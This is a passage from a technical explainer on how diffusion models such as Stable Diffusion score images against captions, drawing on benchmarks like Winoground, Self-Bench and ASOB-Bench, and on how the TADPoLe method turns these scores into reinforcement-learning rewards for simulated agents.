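For an ideal network, it does. The conditional prediction is then the average of all the noise samples that could have produced xₜ from an image matching the prompt. Given xₜ and y, the remaining error a therefore averages to zero. The vector b is fixed once xₜ and y are known, so a·b averages to zero too. If it did not, adding a small multiple of b to the conditional prediction, or subtracting it, would lower the error, and the network would not have been ideal. Hence

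E‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖² − E‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, y)‖² = E‖ε̂(xₜ, t, y) − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²,

where the averages are over noise samples and over matching pairs of images and prompts.

The squared distance lacks the cross term, so it varies less between noise samples. Kong and colleagues found it generally more useful, but it can't be negative, so it can't show that a prompt makes an image less likely. TADPoLe's reward includes both quantities at a single noise level. Luo and colleagues call the squared distance the alignment term and the error reduction the reconstruction term.

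Either estimator can also measure what a single word adds to a prompt. For "kneeling", one would replace the unconditional prediction with the prediction for "a person". Kong and colleagues made comparisons of this kind on captioned photographs. The correlation between the information a word carried alone and what it added to the rest of the caption was 0.89 for nouns but 0.17 for more abstract words, including verbs and adjectives. Most of the abstract words added almost nothing. The verb can often be guessed from the rest of a caption, as "riding" can from "surfboard", but "kneeling" is hard to guess from "a person".

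### A frame that does not match

The proof uses an average over only the images that match the prompt, so it does not cover other images. During training, the reward mostly scores frames that do not match the prompt yet, and the two estimators can disagree completely on these frames.

Suppose a picture is a single number, +1 for kneeling and −1 for standing, and both are equally common. Given the prompt "kneeling", the ideal network always estimates that the clean picture is +1. Without a prompt, it weighs the two possibilities, and its estimate is tanh(αxₜ/σ²). At the noise level where α = σ, averaging over the noise gives these values for the prompt "kneeling":

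| Frame | Error without the prompt | Error with the prompt | Error reduction | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Standing | 0.45 | 4 | −3.55 | 2.65 |

The estimators agree for the kneeling frame. The squared distance is almost six times as large for the standing frame, because the prompt moves the prediction far from what the picture supports, so an agent rewarded only for the squared distance would learn to stand. When integrated over all noise levels, both estimators give log 2 for the kneeling frame, the correct value when the prompt raises the picture's probability from one half to one. For the standing frame, the integrated error reduction is minus infinity and the integrated squared distance is plus infinity.

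A trained network may respond less strongly to a prompt that contradicts the picture. Kong and colleagues used the squared distance to choose between a photograph's true caption and one with its words reordered. On a test of relations between objects, accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 50.0% for the raw denoising error, 51.4% for OpenCLIP and 50% for guessing. So in most cases the true caption changed Stable Diffusion's prediction more than the false one did, although the identity does not guarantee this. However, the experiment compared captions for the same photograph, while a reward based on the squared distance has to compare a frame of the agent kneeling with one of it standing.

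## Relations, attributes and counts

Compositional understanding is the ability to use how a sentence combines its words as well as which words it contains. Matching the captions "a mug left of the plate" and "a plate left of the mug" to the right photographs requires it, because the captions contain the same words and the photographs show the same objects. For pictures, compositional understanding mostly concerns relations (which object is on the left), attributes (which of two objects is red) and counts (two birds or three). A score that treats the caption as an unordered bag of words gives both mug captions the same value for every picture, so it would give a robot arm the same reward for either arrangement.

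### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is the test of reordered captions that Krojer and colleagues later used for image retrieval. Four annotators wrote the captions and chose a stock photograph for each. One pair is "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Another pair describes a person sitting beside a standing dog and a person standing beside a sitting dog. Of the 400 pairs, 141 swap objects and 233 swap relations, which include verbs and adjectives. The other 26 swap both or change a word's part of speech, as when "fire truck" becomes "truck fire".

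Let s(C, I) be a model's score for caption C and image I, and let C₀ belong with I₀ and C₁ with I₁. Each item then has three possible passes:

- Text score: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁). For each image, the right caption wins.
- Image score: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀). For each caption, the right image wins.
- Group score: the item passes both tests.

The text and image tests each require two correct comparisons, so random scores would pass either test on 25% of items. The group score requires both correct pairings to score higher than both wrong ones. This holds for 4 of the 24 ways to order four numbers, so guessing gives 16.7%. Crowd workers reached 89.5% on text, 88.5% on images and 85.5% on the group score. The highest scores among the models that Thrush and colleagues tested were 38.0% on text and 20.5% on images, and none of the models was a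 diffusion model.

The image score resembles a reward because it keeps the caption fixed and compares pictures, while the text score resembles classification. A model can pass the text test and still give a misleading reward, as these invented error reductions illustrate.

| | "a mug left of the plate" | "a plate left of the mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with the mug on the left | 0.0120 | 0.0112 |
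| Photograph with the plate on the left | 0.0135 | 0.0141 |

In each row, the correct caption has the larger error reduction, so the item passes the text test. But in each column, the second photograph has the larger reduction, so the item fails the image test. This could happen if the second photograph shows the mug and plate more clearly, so that any caption naming them reduces the error more. An agent with the prompt "a mug left of the plate" would then earn more reward for a scene with the plate on the left.

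### Choosing captions and choosing pictures

Li and colleagues provided the early evidence that diffusion models might be good at this. They ran their diffusion classifier, with Stable Diffusion 2.0, on Winoground and reported these text scores, in percent (guessing gives 25 in every row):

| What the captions swap | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP (ViT-H/14) | CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
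| Objects | 46.1 | 39.0 | 27.0 |
| Relations | 29.2 | 26.6 | 25.8 |
| Both | 80.8 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| All items | 38.5 | 33.0 | 28.2 |

Stable Diffusion 2.0 has the same text encoder as this OpenCLIP model, so Li and colleagues credit the improvement to how the diffusion model connects words to parts of the image.

The diffusion classifier's lead is less solid than the table suggests. On relation swaps, it got 68 of 233 items right, one and a half standard errors above the 58 or so expected from guessing. Its 80.8% is 21 of 26 items, and the smaller CLIP model in Thrush and colleagues' test also got 21. Those items are also the least compositional, since phrases such as "fire truck" and "truck fire" name different things. The remaining evidence for a lead is the object swaps, where the diffusion classifier got 65 of 141 right and OpenCLIP got 55. When Jeong and colleagues later ran the same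 version of Stable Diffusion, it scored 36% over all items and OpenCLIP scored 34%.

Winoground also measures more than composition. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, sorted the items by what makes them difficult and found only 171 that test composition alone. Others depend on a small or blurry object, an odd photograph, awkward wording or general knowledge. On the 38 items with a hard-to-see detail, CLIP's image score was zero. Diwan and colleagues also paraphrased the captions, which made each item's two captions easy to separate by their text embeddings, but the models still failed to match them to the images. They conclude that the main difficulty may be combining text and image rather than understanding the sentence.

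The image score measures how well a model chooses pictures, which is the direction that matters for a reward. Krojer and colleagues report it, but Li and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues do not. In Krojer and colleagues' results, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a text score of 37.5%, ahead of OpenCLIP at 30.25% and a CLIP model at 26.3%. The ranking reversed on the image score, where Stable Diffusion reached 10.2% with the error reduction, slightly behind OpenCLIP and further behind the CLIP model's 13.8%.

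A model can have an image score below 25% and still pick the right picture about half the time. If one image of each pair always wins, whatever the caption, then half of the single choices are right but no item passes. In general, if a is the share of items with both choices right and b is the share with both wrong, the share of right choices is (1 + a − b)/2. Here a is 0.102, so the model's share of right choices is at most 55.1%. On the SVO pairs that differ in the verb, the same model was right 77% of the time. It can therefore often respond to a changed word when choosing between pictures, but it responds very little to a changed word order.

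Extra training helped only slightly. Krojer and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 109,000 captioned photographs, along with deliberately wrong captions (for example, goats keeping watch on a herd of men) and similar but incorrect photographs. The image score rose to 12.3% and the text score to 39.5%.

A simulator's frames share their background, lighting and objects. Some Winoground items are similar in this way because their two photographs come from the same series. Crowd workers had a group score of 91.3% on these items, but most of the models Thrush and colleagues tested scored zero. CLIP's image score was also zero. Thrush and colleagues suggest that the image encoders may be too weak to distinguish such similar pictures, so one image scores higher with both captions, or one caption scores higher with both images.

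### Thirty-three tasks

Jeong and colleagues extended the evidence from a few benchmarks to ten, divided into 33 tasks. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3-m (the medium-sized model of a newer generation that uses flow matching) with five CLIP models. For each image, they measured the diffusion model's denoising error under every candidate caption at 30 evenly spaced noise levels and chose the caption with the lowest average error, so none of their results cover choosing among images for a given caption.

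The table gives some of their results, in percent. VisMin contains pairs of images with one small difference, and What'sUp contains photographs of household objects in different positions. CLEVR consists of computer-rendered coloured shapes, and SugarCrepe pairs photographs with subtly altered captions.

| Task | Guessing | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3-m | Five CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, VisMin | 25 | 19 | 13 | 44 | 8–9 |
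| Position, What'sUp B | 25 | 27 | 28 | 37 | 24–31 |
| Position, CLEVR | 50 | 49 | 51 | 59 | 50–54 |
| Matching colours to objects, CLEVR | 50 | 63 | 81 | 57 | 49–53 |
| Attributes, SugarCrepe | 50 | 70 | 75 | 67 | 66–75 |
| Objects, VisMin | 25 | 79 | 80 | 46 | 80–91 |
| Objects, SugarCrepe | 50 | 85 | 87 | 72 | 84–92 |
| Counting, VisMin | 25 | 36 | 39 | 26 | 31–65 |

Jeong and colleagues conclude that diffusion classifiers excel at position, do about as well as CLIP on complex attributes, and do worse on objects and counting. For position, the table supports this only for Stable Diffusion 3-m. Versions 1.5 and 2.0 score close to chance on What'sUp and CLEVR, and below it on VisMin, where they often choose the same caption for both images. TADPoLe uses models from the Stable Diffusion 2 family, so the version 2.0 column is the most relevant to its reward. In that column, the denoising error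 carries almost no information about which object is on the left.

The older versions of Stable Diffusion do better on attributes. On CLEVR, Stable Diffusion 2.0 matched colours to objects correctly 81% of the time, while all five CLIP models scored close to chance. On COLA, a set of photographs with several objects and attributes, it scored 50% and the best CLIP model scored 44%. The two OpenCLIP models were far better at counting.

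Another benchmark, ARO, includes a direct test of word order, in which a model chooses between the true caption and four scrambled versions of it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Stable Diffusion 2.0 chose the true caption for 25% of the images in one set and 34% in another, 3-m for 16% and 18%, and one CLIP model for 52% and 59%. A scrambled caption names the same things as the original, and this seems to be enough to lower the denoising error by a similar amount.

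All three versions scored between 48% and 52% on ARO's test of relations, where guessing would score 50%. Kong and colleagues' squared distance did much better than the raw error on a test of this kind, though again only at choosing captions. The estimator may therefore affect sensitivity to relations as much as the model does.

Stable Diffusion 3-m generates the best images of the three models but often classifies least accurately. Its accuracy across the benchmarks was 39%, compared with 43% for the earlier versions. Krojer and colleagues had seen a similar decline with Stable Diffusion XL, and speculated that generating a picture and revising a partly noised one may be different abilities. A denoising score depends on the ability to revise, since the network always starts from a noisy version of an existing picture.

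### Self-Bench: scoring a model's own pictures

Jeong and colleagues suspected that the look of the test images was the cause. Stable Diffusion 3-m tends to generate glossy pictures with the object in the centre, unlike many benchmark images. To remove this difference, called the domain gap, they built Self-Bench from pictures that the three models had generated.

The prompts came from GenEval, a benchmark for image generators, and cover single objects, pairs of objects, colours, colours assigned to two objects, positions and counts. Each model generated four pictures per prompt. For a picture made from "a parking meter left of a teddy bear", the classifier had to choose between "left of", "right of", "above" and "below". Three people inspected every picture, and the main analysis uses only the pictures that all three accepted.

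This inspection also measured how well the models can draw. Of 400 pictures with a prescribed position, the inspectors accepted 6 from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 19 from version 2.0 and 113 from 3-m. On their own accepted pictures, the models chose the right caption this often, in percent:

| Task | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 90 | 98 | 98 |
| Colours of two objects | 83 | 88 | 95 |
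| Position | 67 | 84 | 89 |
| Counting | 76 | 95 | 91 |

Here, models that generate better usually classify better too, with a correlation of 0.77 between drawing a prompt correctly and classifying the accepted pictures correctly. Jeong and colleagues infer that skill at composing scenes carries over to classification, provided the pictures look like the model's own.

Another possible explanation is that a generated picture suits its prompt in ways nobody can see, because the model made it by repeatedly removing noise under that prompt. Jeong and colleagues reply that the classifiers do not simply recover the original prompt, since accuracy was higher on the accepted pictures than on all pictures. But the figures for all pictures suggest that the classifiers do recover it to some extent. Stable Diffusion 1.5 identified the original prompt for 49% of its 400 position pictures, although the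 inspectors had accepted only 6 of them. Guessing gives 25%, and the CLIP models scored between 24% and 34% on the same pictures. Some of the rejected pictures were ambiguous rather than wrong, but that would have helped CLIP as well. A model's high accuracy on its own pictures may therefore overstate how well it would score a simulator's frames, which are not generated from a prompt.

Accuracy fell when the pictures came from another model, and it fell most for 3-m. With two-object pictures, 3-m was right 98% of the time on its own pictures, 57% on version 1.5's and 63% on version 2.0's, an average loss of 38 points. Jeong and colleagues report losses of 33 to 40 points on colours and positions. The two-object pictures were clear enough, because version 2.0 got 85% of version 1.5's right and OpenCLIP got about 95%. The loss on positions is much less certain than the loss on two-object pictures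 because it rests on only 25 accepted pictures from the two older models.

The size of the loss also depends on settings unrelated to composition. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of noise levels from 30 to 100 raised 3-m's accuracy on version 2.0's pairs from 57% to 78%, so sparse sampling accounts for a good part of the apparent domain gap. When Jeong and colleagues lowered the resolution of 3-m's own counting images, its accuracy on them fell from 96% to 58%.

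### Reweighting the noise levels

The usual classifier gives every noise level the same weight. Jeong and colleagues instead chose the caption y with the smallest weighted sum

E(y) = Σₜ wₜ ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, y)‖²,

and fitted the weights wₜ to labelled images. To avoid overfitting, they made wₜ a cubic polynomial in t, used 5% of each dataset for fitting and another 5% for validation, and tested on the rest. The diffusion model itself did not change.

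For 3-m, this raised accuracy on matching colours to objects in CLEVR from 63% to 98%, and on What'sUp A, which tests position, from 30% to 42%. The older versions gained much less. 3-m's errors therefore already contained the information needed for CLEVR, but uniform weights had obscured it by giving uninformative noise levels too much influence. On version 2.0's pictures, more than half of the noise levels gave 3-m an accuracy of zero when used alone.

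An example from Jeong and colleagues illustrates why. They added noise to a picture and had 3-m remove it again under a right or a wrong caption. With little noise, the caption made no difference to the result. With almost pure noise, the model replaced the picture altogether. Only noise levels between 0.73 and 0.93, on a scale from 0 to 1, let it change the picture to suit the caption while keeping the picture's structure.

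They also measured the distance between the average CLIP image embeddings of each dataset and of 3-m's own pictures. Across seven tasks, 3-m tended to gain more from reweighting when this distance was greater. The gains were 35 and 16 points on the two CLEVR tasks and 4 or 5 points on most of the others. CLEVR's scenes are rendered, like a simulator's frames, so uniform weights might also work poorly on those frames if a reward used a model like 3-m. This evidence is weak, because there were only seven tasks and the older versions showed no such pattern.

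The weights that work best differ between tasks and models, and finding them takes labels. Jeong and colleagues tried several substitutes, none of which helped reliably:

- The fixed weights that Clark and Jaini had chosen by hand raised 3-m's accuracy on CLEVR colours from 60% to 75%, but lowered it on What'sUp B from 40% to 29%.
- Using only the noisier half of the levels changed the CLEVR result from 63% to 59%.
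- Adding a learned phrase for the dataset's style to each caption changed CLEVR from 59.1% to 57.1% and What'sUp A from 26.5% to 29.3%.

A zero-shot reward uses only a prompt, so it has no labelled frames for fitting the weights. Labelling frames from early training as matching or not matching "a mug left of the plate" would mean the method was no longer zero-shot, and the same labels could train an ordinary success detector. The frames would also change as the policy improved, so weights fitted to early failures might not suit later near misses.

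### Prompts that differ only in a relation

None of these experiments trained an agent, so the following claims about rewards are inferences. With a prompt such as "a mug left of the plate", a reward from the Stable Diffusion 2 family should rise when a mug and a plate become recognizable in the frame, but change much less when they trade places. An agent could collect most of the available reward by keeping both objects in clear view, wherever they are.

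Distinguishing a door opening from a door closing is a slightly different problem, because a single frame of a half-open door doesn't show which way it is moving. The SVO results suggest that the score can often use a verb to choose between photographs, but this only helps when the actions look different in a still image, as standing and sitting do. A prompt for the end state, such as "an open door", avoids this difficulty but still requires the score to separate frames that differ only in the angle of the door.

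The closest evidence is discouraging but limited. EQBench, one of the ten benchmarks, has three sets of paired images and captions about actions, apparently with about 20 pairs each. Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 55%, 15% and 15% on them, while guessing would score 25%. The CLIP models also scored no higher than 25% on the last two sets.

Relations may be easier to score in frames from a fixed camera than in Winoground's photographs. The two photographs in a Winoground example usually differ in many respects besides the relation, and any of these can raise one image's score. Two frames from a fixed camera differ in far fewer, so even a weak response to the relation might be enough to rank them correctly. An easy check before training is to render a few frames with the door open and a few with it closed, score all of them under both prompts, and see whether the right frames score higher under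 each.

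## Large objects, backgrounds and typical colours

When a robot arm opens a door, only a small part of the frame may change. The arm, the table and the wall fill most of the frame, and a denoising score adds up squared errors over all of it, so each region counts in proportion to its area.

### Counting by area

The denoising error is a sum over the cells of the latent:

‖ε − ε̂‖² = Σᵢ ‖εᵢ − ε̂ᵢ‖².

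A frame of 512 by 512 pixels has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. A door handle of 32 by 32 pixels covers 16 of them, or 0.4%. If the average error is 1 per cell, a 10% fall in the error on the handle lowers the total by 1.6, but a 0.1% rise in the error everywhere else adds 4.1, which more than cancels the improvement.

Subtracting the unconditional error cancels the contribution of a plain wall, but the prompt's effect is still summed over the image, so larger regions can count for more. If "opening a door" improves the prediction a little across the whole door and a lot on the handle, the rest of the door can still contribute more than the handle because it covers more cells. TADPoLe's alignment term also sums squared distances over cells, and since these are never negative, effects in different regions can't cancel.

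Large regions also add random variation. Suppose each cell's error reduction varies between noise samples with standard deviation s, independently of the other cells. The sum over 4,096 cells then has a standard deviation of 64s. If opening the door changes the error reduction by d in each of the handle's 16 cells, the total changes by 16d, so d must be 4s to match one standard deviation. For an object covering 1,024 cells, d would only need to be s/16. Neighbouring cells probably vary together in a real network, so these figures are only a guide.

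The network predicts the noise in each cell from the whole picture, so an object's effect on the score depends on more than its area. A small object can change predictions far from it, as when a steering wheel might help the network recognize a car's interior.

### Colours on the wrong object

Fathi and colleagues used ASOB-Bench (attribute binding, size-order bias and background dependency) to test what diffusion classifiers rely on. Their OpenCLIP baseline shares Stable Diffusion 2's text encoder, so differences between the two must come from the rest of the model, its training or the scoring.

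The attribute tests look for misbinding, which means giving one object a property that belongs to another. A picture might contain a strawberry and a banana, and the classifier has to prefer "a red strawberry and another object" to "a yellow strawberry and another object". Besides fruit in natural colours, Fathi and colleagues used generated fruit in unnatural ones, such as purple bananas, and generated objects with five other kinds of property. They summarize the results with a measure called concept association bias (CAB):

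CAB = (misbinding rate − correct rate + 1) / 2.

It is 1 if the classifier always chooses the other object's property and 0 if it always chooses the correct one. The rates below are percentages.

| Property | Correct, SD 2 | Correct, OpenCLIP | Misbound, SD 2 | Misbound, OpenCLIP | CAB, SD 2 | CAB, OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colour | 21.2 | 11.2 | 64.0 | 86.7 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
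| Unnatural colour | 61.5 | 61.9 | 33.9 | 36.1 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Part | 11.2 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 60.2 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Material | 7.9 | 25.9 | 15.6 | 44.5 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Shape | 55.4 | 38.2 | 44.6 | 61.9 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Size | 53.3 | 33.8 | 46.7 | 66.2 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Temperature | 48.7 | 25.8 | 51.3 | 74.2 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Stable Diffusion misbinds less than OpenCLIP in every row, but that doesn't always mean it binds better. Its two-object accuracy was 18 points lower than OpenCLIP's for material, although Fathi and colleagues write that it was higher in every category. On parts and materials, Stable Diffusion chose neither object's property about three-quarters of the time, which reduces misbinding without improving accuracy. For shape, size and temperature, the correct and misbound rates add up to 100%, so chance accuracy is 50%. Stable Diffusion scored close to that, while OpenCLIP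 scored below it because it systematically favoured the wrong answer.

Typical colour associations can distort the score when objects have their natural colours. In a picture of an orange carrot and a purple aubergine, the word "carrot" already implies orange, so adding "orange" to the prompt gives the network little new information. Adding "purple" helps it predict the aubergine, which the prompt otherwise describes only as "another object". The total error can then be lower for "a purple carrot" than for "an orange carrot". With unnatural colours, "carrot" no longer implies the right colour, and both classifiers matched the colour to the right object more often than to the wrong one.

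Fathi and colleagues looked for this mechanism with two kinds of map. For an error heatmap, they denoised the picture in one step under one prompt and measured how much each pixel differed from the original. When the carrot was orange and the aubergine purple, the differences were concentrated on the aubergine, whether the prompt described an orange, purple or green carrot. After they swapped the colours, the differences were concentrated on the carrot.

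An attention map shows how much weight the network gives a word in each part of the picture. The weight for "carrot" was highest on the carrot with the prompt "an orange carrot", but highest on the aubergine with "a purple carrot". The attention pattern was nearly the same for fruit in unnatural colours. Fathi and colleagues therefore attribute the attention to the colour word in the prompt, and the errors to the colour associations the network has learned.

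The heatmaps only partly explain the classifier's choices. The classifier compares errors between prompts, so a large error on the aubergine has no influence if it is equally large under every prompt. A map of the difference between two prompts' errors would be more direct evidence. In another example, Fathi and colleagues fully denoised a picture of a table and a clock with the prompt "a square table and another object". Square forms appeared on the round clock, while the table hardly changed. When they left out "square", the clock did not change. This shows that a property in the prompt can be applied to the wrong object, though the example covers only one scene.

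Prompt wording affects the score about as much as the choice of model. Across 12 phrasings of the colour test, Stable Diffusion's CAB ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, a wider spread than the gap between the two models on natural colours. "A {colour} {fruit} in a complex scene" had one of the lowest scores, and "a {fruit} colored {colour} alongside another object" had the highest.

### Size and word order

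Fathi and colleagues ran the size test on ComCo, a set of pictures with two to five objects, one noticeably larger than the rest. The classifier chooses between a correct caption and one that replaces a single object. In the easier version, the correct caption names the largest object first and the wrong caption replaces it. In the harder version, the correct caption names the largest object last and the wrong caption replaces a smaller one.

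Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell 37 points, from 95.3% in the easier version to 58.5% in the harder one, where guessing would score 50%. OpenCLIP's fell 23 points, from 99.7% to 76.8%.

The two versions differ in both object size and word order, so accuracy alone can't show which one causes the drop in accuracy. With correct captions, the largest object's share of the error was almost the same whether the caption named it first or last, so Fathi and colleagues conclude that size is the cause. With wrong captions, the error was concentrated on the replaced object when it was the largest, but in the harder version the replaced object had less error than the average of the others. In one example, a large fork that both captions named correctly added enough error to hide the effect of the replacement.

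OpenCLIP doesn't sum errors over the image and still lost 23 points, so that summing can't be the whole explanation. Size probably also affects how well either model represents an object. Still, Stable Diffusion's larger drop would be expected if its score weights objects by area.

### Backgrounds

The background test used photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, with 525 pictures in each condition. ImageNet-B supplied the original photographs and versions in which an image generator had replaced the background, using either the class name or an automatic caption. Two further versions had backgrounds with conflicting colours or textures. Fathi and colleagues also removed the background altogether. Accuracy is in percent.

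| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 97.5 |
| Generated from the class name | 97.0 | 99.6 |
| Generated from a caption | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8 | 92.0 |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4 | 90.1 |
| None | 81.3 | 97.1 |

Conflicting colours lowered Stable Diffusion's accuracy by 15 points, and conflicting textures lowered it by 19. Fathi and colleagues report a drop of about 2 points for OpenCLIP, but the drops in their table are 5.5 and 7.4. OpenCLIP's accuracy also started closer to 100%, which makes its drops look smaller. Conflicting textures quadrupled its error rate and roughly tripled Stable Diffusion's.

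Stable Diffusion seems to use an object's surroundings as evidence for what the object is. Removing the background lowered its accuracy by 10 points, but OpenCLIP's by less than half a point. A background generated from the class name raised Stable Diffusion's accuracy by 5.5 points.

These results come from small subsets because scoring is slow. The attribute tests used 1,500 pairs of natural fruit, 669 of unnatural fruit and 600 for each of the other properties, and the background tests used the 20 classes with the best image quality. Fathi and colleagues repeated some tests with Stable Diffusion 3. Its accuracy fell from 75.6% to 48.2% between the two size tests, and from 42.1% on ordinary backgrounds to 26.7% with conflicting textures. The tendencies therefore persist in a different kind of diffusion model, but this one is a poor classifier even on ordinary backgrounds.

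A classifier can score the whole picture without depending on the background. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* trained a diffusion model from scratch on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds usually appear on water and land birds on land. Its accuracy was 79.4% on the group of pictures it handled worst, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier. The paper's explanation is that an ordinary classifier can stop learning once the background predicts most labels, while a generative model has to learn the bird as well and can then give more weight to whichever feature predicts the label more consistently.

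This model learned from labelled pictures of birds, including some on the wrong background, while Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures on the web. If the pictures captioned "a camel" nearly always showed sand, the prompt would also change Stable Diffusion's prediction over the sand, which usually covers more of the picture than the camel does.

### Associations with groups of people

The score can also reflect associations between people and words that describe nothing visible. To test this in GDBench, Krojer and colleagues compared how strongly pictures of two groups matched pleasant words such as "joy" and unpleasant ones such as "corrupt", using the error reduction as the score. For each picture, they subtracted the average score for unpleasant words from the average for pleasant ones. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard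 deviation over all the pictures.

With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the effect size was 0.94 in favour of Christians over Muslims, 0.63 for Americans over Arabs and 0.84 for heterosexual over LGBT people. The average absolute effect over ten comparisons was 0.65, compared with 0.79 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 1.09 and 1.26 for two CLIP models. Krojer and colleagues caution that religion and sexuality are not always visible in a picture, and that a small effect size doesn't prove that a model is fair.

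Random noise may explain part of the difference from CLIP. Krojer and colleagues used 20 noise draws per score. The resulting random variation, which CLIP similarity lacks, raises the standard deviation and so reduces the effect size.

*Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models* (Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this explanation. In its experiments, Stable Diffusion 2.1 chose between a male-dominated and a female-dominated profession, such as carpenter and nurse, for portraits with no sign of the person's work. On portraits it had generated, the model chose the male-dominated profession for 64% of men and 28% of women. On photographs of real people, the gap between men and women grew from 16 points with one noise draw to 36 with 100, so the extra draws that make a score more accurate also reveal more of its bias.

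### A rendered robot scene

How these results would affect a reward is again an inference. In a typical Meta-World task, the handle, button or lever is small, while the arm and table are large. If the arm covers 15% of the latent, it covers about 38 times as many cells as a 16-cell handle. A change in the arm's pose that slightly alters the score in each of the arm's cells could outweigh a much larger change on the handle. The agent might then learn to hold the arm in a high-scoring pose, wherever the handle is.

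None of the twelve prompts that Luo and colleagues used for Meta-World mentions a robot arm. The phrase "opening a door" probably accompanied many more pictures of human hands than of robot arms in the training data, so the prompt could make the prediction over the arm look more like a hand. This would affect the alignment term even if the door never moved. In "pushing a white mug towards the coffee machine", the word "white" could raise the score if any other white object is in view.

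The background may matter less than the ImageNet-B results suggest. Those tests changed the background between pictures, while a fixed camera shows the same one in every frame. The background's average contribution to the score is therefore roughly constant and hardly affects which frame scores higher, though the background still adds random variation. The arm can change that contribution by covering or uncovering parts of the background. An artificial background could also make the whole scene harder for the network to recognize, which would weaken the prompt's effect on the handle.

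The experimental evidence on how object size and background affect TADPoLe's reward is indirect. Agents trained with the reward opened the Meta-World door in some runs, while agents trained on the sparse success signal alone never did, so a small handle and an artificial scene do not make the reward useless. Luo and colleagues' ablations varied the reward's weights and normalization, not object size or background. Rocamonde and colleagues tested textures and camera position, but with CLIP similarity rather than a denoising reward. Moving the camera to half the distance would make the handle cover about four times as many cells, so training from both distances would directly test how area affects a denoising reward.

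## How TADPoLe computes its reward

TADPoLe gives an agent a reward after every action, based on how much a prompt changes a diffusion model's noise prediction for the resulting frame. The abstract of *Text-Aware Diffusion Policies*, an earlier version of the method, describes the agent as a trainable video renderer. The agent's actions determine the frames, so a model that has learned which pictures go with which sentences can score those frames against a prompt.

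### From an action to a reward

Luo and colleagues use Stable Diffusion 2.1 without changing any of its weights. At each step of an episode, their program does the following:

1. The policy picks an action from the simulator's current state. The simulator computes the next state and renders it as a frame.
2. The program encodes the frame as a latent and draws one noise level (between 400 and 500 for poses) and one noise sample ε. Mixing them with the latent gives a noisy latent x̃.
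3. Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in x̃ twice, once with the prompt y and once without it.
4. The program computes the alignment and reconstruction terms from the two predictions.
5. It multiplies each term by a fixed weight, compresses the results with a function called symlog, and adds them.
6. It stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state as training data for the policy.

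Leaving the noise level out of the notation, the two terms are

r_align = ‖ε̂(x̃, y) − ε̂(x̃)‖²

r_rec = ‖ε̂(x̃) − ε‖² − ‖ε̂(x̃, y) − ε‖².

The reward is

r = symlog(2000 · r_align) + symlog(200 · r_rec).

The alignment term has ten times the weight of the reconstruction term, but it does not measure denoising error. The true noise ε is used to make the noisy latent but does not appear in the term's formula, so the alignment term could be large or zero even if both noise predictions were badly wrong. The results for diffusion classifiers, which compare denoising errors, therefore apply directly only to the reconstruction term.

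Luo and colleagues include the reconstruction term to encourage natural-looking behaviour. They reason that if the model predicts the noise accurately when given the prompt, the frame must be plausible under the model. However, the term measures how much the prompt reduces the prediction error, not how small the error is. A strange-looking frame with large errors both with and without the prompt still gets a positive value if the error with the prompt is slightly smaller.

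### Symlog

Symlog is a logarithm that also accepts zero and negative numbers:

symlog(u) = sign(u) · ln(1 + |u|).

Symlog handles negative values, which matters because the reconstruction term is negative whenever the prompt makes the prediction worse. It barely changes values near zero, so 0.1 becomes about 0.095. It shrinks larger values much more, with 1 becoming 0.69, 10 becoming 2.40 and 100 becoming 4.62.

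In an invented example, a frame has an alignment term of 0.0005 and a reconstruction term of 0.0002. The scaled values are 1 and 0.04, and the reward is 0.69 + 0.04 = 0.73. If the reconstruction term were −0.0002 instead, the reward would be 0.65. When the two terms are similar in size, the alignment term provides nearly all of the reward.

Luo and colleagues chose the weights partly to keep the reward roughly between 0 and 1. For the alignment term alone to give a reward of 1, r_align must be about 0.0009. That value is plausible if the program averages the squared differences over the numbers in the latent instead of summing them. Their formula shows a sum, but they call the quantity a mean squared error.

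### Training the policy

The reward is a single number, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it, and no gradient has to pass through the diffusion model or the renderer. Luo and colleagues chose TD-MPC (temporal difference learning for model predictive control), which trains a small model of the simulator along with the policy. The model predicts how an action will change the agent's state and what reward will follow.

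To choose an action, TD-MPC samples 512 sequences of five actions, along with a few that the policy network proposes. It scores each sequence by the rewards that the small model predicts for those five steps plus an estimate of the return afterwards. It then samples new sequences similar to the best 64, repeats this 12 times for the humanoid, and executes the first action of the resulting plan. Stable Diffusion scores only the frames that the simulator renders and is not used in planning. The small model learns to predict those scores from the agent's state and action.

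Training one policy takes about 4 million noise predictions, two for each of 2 million steps. Luo and colleagues ran every experiment on a single V100 graphics card. The official code is brown-palm's *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning (TADPoLe)*. To train a new pose with it, the user runs the humanoid's standing task with a different prompt, such as "a person doing splits".

### Scoring a window of frames

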